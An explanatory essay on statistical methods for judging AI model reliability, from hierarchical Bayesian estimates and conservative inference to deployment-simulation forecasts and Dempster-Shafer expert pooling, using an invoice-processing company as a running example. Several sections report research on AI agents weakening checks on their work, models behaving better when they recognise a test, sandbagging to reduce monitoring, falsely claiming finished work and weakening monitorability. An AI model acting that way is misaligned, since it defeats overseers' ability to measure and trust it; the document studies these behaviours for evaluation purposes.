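A model usually does several kinds of task, and testers may have many results for one kind and few for another. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles this with partial pooling. Each kind of task gets its own estimate, but the estimates share a common prior, so results on one kind also affect the estimates for the others. The estimate for a kind with few results depends heavily on results from the other kinds, while the estimate for a kind with many depends mostly on its own.

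In one example, HiBayES tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated reliability is 0.47 on coding (95 per cent interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 on reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Averaging over all the questions would give about 0.78, because most of them are about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the coding and reasoning estimates, at about 0.65. Someone whose work was nine-tenths coding and one-tenth reasoning would see a reliability of about 0.51, so neither overall figure would be right for them.

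Luettgau and colleagues also ran several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Ten attempts at a task therefore provided little more information than one, so the researchers used a version of the statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. On an agent benchmark, the approach's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results.

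### HIP-LLM

To get a reliability for actual use, the company needs to know its operational profile, the mix of tasks the model will meet and how often each occurs. Miller and HiBayES both implicitly assume that the test questions already have the right mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, propose a method, HIP-LLM, that makes the mix explicit and also replaces the single prior with a set of priors. It works as follows:

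1. The assessor divides the model's work into domains, such as coding and reading, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as two kinds of coding task. Each receives a weight equal to its share of actual use.
2. Testers run the model on independent tasks from each subdomain and count the successes.
3. Each subdomain's reliability has a beta prior with mean μ and weight ν. All subdomains in a domain share the same μ and ν, so results in one inform the others. Results in one domain have no effect on another.
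4. The assessor does not know μ and ν exactly, so each has a distribution of its own: a beta distribution with parameters a and b for μ, and a gamma distribution with parameters c and d for ν. The assessor gives a range for each of these four parameters instead of a single value.
5. A computer works out the updated distribution of the reliability for many combinations of a, b, c and d within the ranges. The lowest and highest resulting curves form an envelope around all the others.
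6. The weights from step 1 combine the subdomain reliabilities into an overall reliability p. The probability of getting through the next n tasks without a failure is pⁿ, which also has an envelope.

Step 4 can produce a wider set of priors than intended if the assessor does not check which combinations of parameter values the chosen ranges allow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and gives this opinion the weight of 30 to 100 observations. They translate it into values of a from 8 to 18, b from 2 to 4 and c from 3 to 10, with d fixed at 0.1. The expected value of μ is a/(a + b), so these ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives an expected reliability of only 0.67.

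Step 6 matters because a model is much less likely to complete a long run of tasks without error than a single task. With an overall reliability of 0.96, it has a 66 per cent chance of processing ten invoices in a row correctly and a 2 per cent chance of processing 100. The company can absorb a few double payments, so it does not need an unbroken run, but someone using a model to control machinery might.

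The researchers tried the method on four models, using two sets of coding problems and two reading tests. Their results show how much a model's reliability can depend on the operational profile. GPT-4o got 91 per cent of the questions right on one reading test, BoolQ, and 55 per cent on the other, RACE-H. If nine-tenths of a user's tasks resembled BoolQ and the rest resembled RACE-H, its reliability would be about 0.87, and with the opposite mix it would be about 0.59. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 per cent, the same change would lower reliability only from about 0.89 to 0.85. The scores may be inaccurate, because the paper's text ranks Claude Haiku 3.5 last on RACE-H while its results table ranks it first.

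They also compared methods on simulated data with a true reliability of 0.586. These are the 90 per cent intervals when each method had the correct operational profile:

| Method | 1,900 simulated tasks | 19,000 simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial with a uniform prior | 0.549 to 0.606 | 0.584 to 0.602 |
| HiBayES | 0.546 to 0.601 | 0.584 to 0.603 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.545 to 0.610 | 0.583 to 0.602 |

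With 1,900 tasks, the interval from the set of priors was about one percentage point wider than the intervals from the other methods. With 19,000 tasks, the widths were almost the same. The choice of prior therefore matters mainly when there are few test results. The comparison gives only one set of estimates for each sample size, so it does not show how often each method's intervals would contain the true value.

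HIP-LLM's main limitation is that it assumes tasks are independent, each run in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say it should not be applied to long conversations or to agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools, which excludes most agent work. It would suit an invoice model that starts afresh with each bill, but not an agent that keeps notes on suppliers, because one wrong bank account in the notes could misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

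The researchers also tested a model that keeps its memory by asking it 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. To represent the effect, they raised the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 0.915 to as much as 0.945, and the envelopes moved up smoothly. But this tests only a change in accuracy. If mistakes came in clusters, the same number of tests would also provide less information, and the envelopes should become wider.

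### Very high reliability

For some uses, even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is far too high. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. At 3,000 invoices a month, the company would need more than eight years to run that many tests, and it would probably have replaced the model by then. Automatic marking can make tests far cheaper, but only for tasks where a computer can recognise the right answer.

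Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. Both concern software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, which may be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli added that running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

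Littlewood and Strigini also expressed the limit in Bayesian terms. If someone has seen a system work for a certain time without failing, and has no other evidence, they should give it only about an even chance of working for the same time again. The beta-binomial model gives the same answer. If every reliability is equally likely at the start, then after n successes the probability of another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half.

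Even this may be too generous. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that when there are few or no failures, a uniform prior can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions because it adds unjustified assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference responds to both problems. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90 per cent confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001, an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018). Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an exact solution for the lowest probability that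 the next m tasks will all succeed.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and has no view about how often it would fail if that were wrong. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives the following results for the next 1,000 tasks. The last column uses the 95 per cent bound from testing alone.

| Failure-free tests so far | Lowest probability that the next 1,000 all succeed | Probability at the 95% bound |
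|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | no bound |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 0.74 |

Before any tests, the worst case is that the remaining 10 per cent of the probability is on a system that always fails. The first test would expose such a system, so after 1,000 passes the worst case is a failure rate of about 0.07 per cent. A system with that rate has nearly an even chance of passing 1,000 tests, and slightly more than an even chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 tasks.

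The worst-case prior puts the other 90 per cent of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest the assessor's statement allows. More failure-free tests cannot lower that rate, so the result never exceeds 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.990.

The method needs far fewer tests mainly because the assessor is already 90 per cent confident. If the assessor were only 50 per cent confident, the figure after 1,000 passes would be 0.82 instead of 0.96. Salako and Muhammad mention several kinds of evidence that could support such confidence in conventional software, including detailed analysis of the code, the quality of the development process and a long record of successful operation elsewhere. An AI model can have a good record elsewhere, but nobody can inspect its learned behaviour line by line, so 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be much harder to defend.

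The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly changed the conservative result. An assessor of an invoice model would have to allow for dependence, since one new invoice layout could cause a series of mistakes.

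## Whether test results carry over to real use

An interval from test results describes how a model does under test conditions. If the company's model gets 96 per cent of 1,500 test invoices right, the 95 per cent interval is 0.950 to 0.970, but this allows only for chance in which invoices were sampled. Reliability in use can fall outside the interval if the real work has a different mix of tasks, or if the model has different tools or instructions, or behaves differently because it recognises a test. If these differences could move reliability by two percentage points either way, the company should use 0.93 to 0.99 instead. Testing more invoices would narrow the first interval but would not reduce the two points added on each side.

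### A different mix of tasks

Suppose the company takes on more small suppliers, and handwritten invoices rise from one in ten to one in five. The model gets these right less often than printed ones, so with the earlier figures its reliability falls from 0.96 to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.93, which is below the threshold. The company can redo this calculation only if it knows the new mix and has tested the model on every kind of invoice in it.

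Failure rates can differ greatly between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often AI coding agents weakened checks on their work without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, but in 0.0 per cent of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. The sampling error in the public figure is about 0.4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap. The two groups may have used different models, so differences in their tasks may not account for the whole gap.

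### A different environment

A model in use works with particular instructions, tools and software. The invoice model might do well on clean text copies in a test but then have to read crooked scans or query an accounting database that sometimes fails to respond. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a realistic test in which a model designs and sets up a company's security systems. Even if the model mistakes the test for real work, the result may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a different cybersecurity role.

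Task length matters too. In July 2026, OpenAI described how, after several incidents, it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. It concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. It then built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, June 2026). In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The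 model seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests much less often in the reasoning it wrote while doing the work. Such mentions appeared in 26.8 per cent of samples from tests for scheming, 1.2 per cent of samples from tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. For its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate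 of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can use the 43 per cent to correct a test score. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card in which OpenAI also reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

These counts may be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the openly available models it examined, but notes that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts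 on but doesn't state.

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is a tentative result from a single task, but Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the same pattern in other experiments, where removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

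### Worse results in tests than in use

A test can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations, which came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning that it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

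The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. However, a model's guess about what the test measured mattered most. Models respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly. When they instead guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which gave them a reason to dismiss a genuine warning as an attacker's trick, they respected it in only 22.8 per cent.

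These figures show only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The study's main weaknesses are that its test cases only roughly match the real cases and that six models are a small sample.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

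Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a model's score, so a company can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. For example, an invoice model given a batch of false bills might approve more of them than usual if it interpreted the batch as a test of obedience, but fewer if it interpreted the batch as a test of fraud detection.

A biased score can still help compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use. The company could use such a test to choose the better of two models, but it could not use the score to estimate how reliable either one is.

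### Forecasts from real conversations

Deployment simulation, the method Williams and colleagues studied, builds a test out of real use. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking, another AI model, then grades each reply for the kinds already known, and the share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast. After release, GPT-5 Thinking also grades the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

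The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

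Across three releases and 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The correlation is less impressive than it may look. The realised rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so forecasts could separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour and still be wrong by a factor of three each time. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

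| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Realised rate | Realised rate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it had not | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual value. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model.

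Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The test did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates had hardly moved. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only three of the other nine, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

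The simulation was better at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. It correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content over the three releases. Testing with a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past correctly predicted seven.

### Where the errors came from

The researchers separated two causes of error by having GPT-5.4 also write new replies in its own real conversations. Any difference between the new replies and the original ones comes from the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing the new replies with those GPT-5.4 wrote in GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of a different mix of conversations.

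Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between their simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether that was enough.

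Evaluation awareness seems to have been a smaller problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of its simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of its real ones as tests. Changes over time may matter more. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. An accurate forecast for one month could therefore be wrong for the next.

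Simulating agents is harder, because a test cannot let an unreleased model send real emails or change live files. Williams and colleagues had another AI model generate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the model generating the responses could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistencies in such responses can still reveal a simulation, and that models are getting better at spotting them.

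The invoice company could do something similar by running a new model on last month's bills in a copy of its accounting system. It would have to make sure the copy could not send payments.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Few people outside an AI developer can get a random sample of its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compares the results with real use across 19 categories.

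Of the forecasts, 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the realised rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but it would rarely settle a choice like the company's. An error rate forecast at 1 per cent could really be anywhere from 0.1 to 11 per cent, a range that includes the 5 per cent threshold. For the six categories most closely linked to agent work, the average forecast error was about 37 times as large as for the others, though a few very bad forecasts could dominate such an average. The old conversations are mostly short and contain little work with tools.

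### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even if a test simulates real use perfectly, a sample of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses prompts that came close to causing a failure. For each test prompt, it estimates the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. If that output is a particular piece of text, this probability can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For broader behaviours, the paper samples many replies to the same prompt. A test with no failures can therefore still show how close the worst prompts came to causing one.

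They found a regular pattern among the highest values of p. If S is the share of prompts whose probability is at least p, then log S plotted against −log(−log p) is close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the highest values in a small test and extend it to the much larger number of prompts expected in use. In the following made-up example, the exponent of p halves each time the share of prompts falls tenfold:

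| Share of prompts | Probability of the harmful output is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or about 32% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would cover the first three rows and probably produce no harmful output. The last two rows come from extending the line. Among 100,000 prompts in real use, there would typically be one that produced the harmful output about a third of the times it was run.

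Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Their method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the straight-line trend in the test results continues beyond the range tested. Both assumptions could fail for an invoice department. For example, a fraudster who keeps altering a false bill until one gets through would break the first assumption, because those bills are not a random sample.

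Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations in tests than occurs in real use, then correcting the estimate for the difference. This would still miss failures that arise only when a model gets new tools, if nothing in the older conversations triggers them.

### Using past errors to set the next interval

A record of past forecasts can show how wide the next forecast's interval should be. Dividing the realised rate by the forecast rate gives a ratio for each past forecast. If there are 20 such ratios, and the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, it has a 20 in 21 chance of being no larger than the largest so far and a 19 in 21 chance of being no larger than the second largest.

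Suppose the company has a record exactly like the one for GPT-5.4 and forecasts a 1 per cent error rate for its new invoice model.

| Confidence in the upper limit | Multiply the forecast by | Highest error rate | Expected value per invoice at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (16 in 21) | 2.2 | 2.2% | gain of $5.60 |
| 90% (19 in 21) | 3.5 | 3.5% | gain of $3.00 |
| 95% (20 in 21) | 21 | 21% | loss of $32.00 |

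A company satisfied with 90 per cent confidence would rely on the model, but one that wanted 95 per cent could not yet decide. The difference is due entirely to the calculator hacking forecast. A company that wanted 99 per cent confidence would need at least 99 past errors.

The calculation also treats the 20 errors as independent, but they all came from one release, one simulation and one grader. A fault in the simulation could affect many categories at once, just as an unfamiliar layout affects every invoice from one supplier. Sixty forecasts from three releases may be little more useful than three observations for predicting how well the method will work on a new model.

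A record of past underestimates can also be a good guide for only some kinds of behaviour. Across the nine categories of harmful content that Williams and colleagues tabulate for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the worst underestimate for GPT-5.2 was by a factor of 4.0. Using that factor as the limit for GPT-5.4 would have worked in all nine categories, since the worst underestimate for GPT-5.4 was by a factor of 3.5. The same limit would have failed badly for calculator hacking, which depends on a tool.

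The record is no longer a guide when the next model, or the way it is used, differs from earlier ones in a way that affects the errors. New tools, new kinds of customer and a better ability to recognize tests could all make such a difference. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Improving the simulation should make new errors smaller, but it also makes the old errors less relevant.

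The grader can also be a problem, because both the forecast and the measured outcome depend on it. If it misses half of all misbehaviour, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. Williams and colleagues rely on models' written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and they warn that future models may reveal less in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The invoice company is better placed, because it can check for double payments against its suppliers' statements, which do not depend on any AI model's judgement.

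## Expert judgement expressed as belief, disbelief and ignorance

Some questions about an AI model cannot be answered by testing. The invoice company cannot test how likely its model's training was to go badly, because it has only one model and no record of similar training runs. It has to ask experts, and their disagreement could easily leave it with the earlier range of 1 to 30 per cent. A single percentage also does not show how much the expert knows. Someone who has studied hundreds of training runs and someone who has studied none might both answer "20 per cent". Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, separates the evidence for a statement, the evidence against it, and ignorance.

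### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes using this theory for expert judgements about AI. Lohn introduces the theory with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

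The theory divides a total of 1, called mass, among sets of possible answers. Each face of the die contributes 1/6.

| Set of answers | Faces | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| star | the one with a star | 1/6 |
| no star | the two blank ones | 2/6 |
| star or no star | the three unseen ones | 3/6 |

Belief in a statement is the total mass on sets whose answers all make it true. Plausibility is the total mass on sets with at least one answer that makes it true, which equals 1 minus the Belief in the statement's opposite. For a star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. If the person had seen every face, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

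A person who had to name one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. This assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would say 5/12.

### What an expert may mean by 25 per cent

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that something will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

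The brief applies this to a study in which two groups of forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The "concerned" group's estimate was 0.25 and the "skeptics'" was 0.001, a 250-fold difference. But an expert who says 25 per cent could have any of these opinions:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert means |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | I know enough to give a probability, and it is 25% |
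| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | I know very little, but a quarter of what I know points to extinction |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | I have some evidence for extinction and none against it |

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C/(C + N), which gives 0.25 for the first two. The third expert uses "probability" to mean Belief in the theory's sense.

The two groups could even have the same Belief in extinction. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, and differ only in the evidence against extinction and the amount of ignorance. However, nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes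 tend to be slow. In addition to the usual question about probability, Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The conversion formula is a weak point in the proposal because it ignores I. It gives the third triplet a probability of 1, although that expert is three-quarters ignorant. A formula that split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give the second triplet a probability of 0.499. When ignorance is high, the probability depends almost entirely on the choice of formula, so it is better to ask experts for the triplet directly.

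### Discounting a source

The theory's best-known example is a witness of doubtful reliability. In Lohn's version, Mrs Peacock, who is 80 per cent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right by accident. The remaining 0.2 is ignorance, so the Plausibility of guilt is 1.

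Reliability here means the probability that the testimony deserves trust, and the testimony is at least that likely to be right. If the company gave its invoice model a reliability of 0.96, an approval would justify a Belief of 0.96 that the invoice was correct. The model would then be right at least 96 per cent of the time, which is enough for the company to rely on it.

To discount a source, an analyst multiplies C and N by the source's reliability α and moves the rest to ignorance. An expert at [0.2, 0.8, 0] with a reliability of 30 per cent becomes

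[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Belief falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and Plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76.

The calculation needs a value for α, which is uncertain when the source is the AI model. If α could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the Plausibility in this example could be anywhere from 0.92 down to 0.28. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) describes a way to learn α from data. A small neural network sets each source's α by comparing that source's evidence with the average across all the sources. The method leaves the first source undiscounted as a reference, so it still requires trusting that source. It also needs training data, which is scarce in the cases where people turn to experts.

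Asking a language model to do the discounting is risky too. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, Gemma and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions that came with a predictor's answer and stated accuracy. With four options, an accuracy of 25 per cent makes the answer uninformative, and an accuracy of 0 per cent rules it out. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer at both accuracies.

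### Combining two experts

Suppose the company asks two experts whether its model's training went badly. One is 15 per cent certain that it did and the other 20 per cent, the figures Lohn uses for two imaginary experts on catastrophe. If each is certain of the opposite for the remainder, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying the masses:

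- Both experts point to bad training: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to good training: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

The rule discards the contradictory part, called the conflict, and divides the other two by 1 − 0.29 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule instead moves the conflict to ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. When one expert has some ignorance, the product of that ignorance and the other expert's belief counts towards belief, and the same applies to disbelief.

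With the earlier payoffs, relying on the model is worthwhile if the probability of bad training is below about 11.4 per cent. The last column of this table uses Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest values of that probability.

| Treatment of the two experts | Belief in bad training | Plausibility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is certainty, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 | rely on the model |
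| Remainder is certainty, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 | undecided |
| Remainder is ignorance, either rule | 0.32 | 1 | keep the staff check |
| Remainder is certainty, 30% reliability, Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 | undecided |
| Remainder is certainty, logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 | keep the staff check |

Either expert's figure alone, 15 or 20 per cent, would lead the company to keep the staff check. Dempster's rule leads it to drop the check, because the rule counts each expert's case for good training as separate evidence. When neither expert assigns any mass to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem starting from even odds. Using the rule is reasonable only if the experts have independent evidence. If both read the same test report, the rule counts that report twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases. With equal weights, this method takes the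 geometric mean of the experts' masses and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the answer stays between the two opinions.

Independence is also a problem when the sources are AI systems. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) lists current uses of Dempster-Shafer theory with language models, including detecting made-up content, resolving conflicts between retrieved documents and combining the verdicts of several AI judges. *GSAR* (2026), which presents a method for checking the claims of AI agents, avoids the full combination rule because the outputs of tools used in one investigation are not independent, and modelling their dependence would take too much computing.

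### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when sources conflict strongly. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) works through the standard example, in which two doctors diagnose the same patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

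One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor assigned a mass of exactly zero to the other's main diagnosis and none to ignorance. If both were right to rule those diagnoses out, only the tumour would remain possible, and Bayes' theorem would give the same answer. Doctors can rarely justify such certainty, and discounting their judgements even slightly changes the result substantially. If each doctor has a reliability of 90 per cent, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 0.47 in meningitis, 0.47 in concussion and 0.01 in a tumour, with 0.05 left as ignorance.

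Others change the rule for combining the reports. Yager's version would put 0.9999 on ignorance, meaning that the doctors' reports leave the diagnosis almost entirely undecided. Philippe Smets proposed not redistributing the conflict, and treating it as a sign that the true diagnosis may not be on the list.

Bychkova and colleagues would replace the theory with possibility theory, which combines two sources by taking the lower of their possibilities for each answer. They report that this leaves meningitis and concussion both fully possible. But each doctor considers the other's diagnosis impossible, so this rule should give each of those diagnoses a possibility of 0, and the tumour would still rank highest at 0.01. Their practical advice to report a large conflict as a warning and find out why the sources disagree is more convincing. Lohn accepts that the various combination rules can give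 paradoxical and very different results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

### Why Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds

For the die, Belief and Plausibility are true bounds on the probability of rolling a star. The evidence shows that between one and four of the six faces have stars, so the probability is between 1/6 and 4/6.

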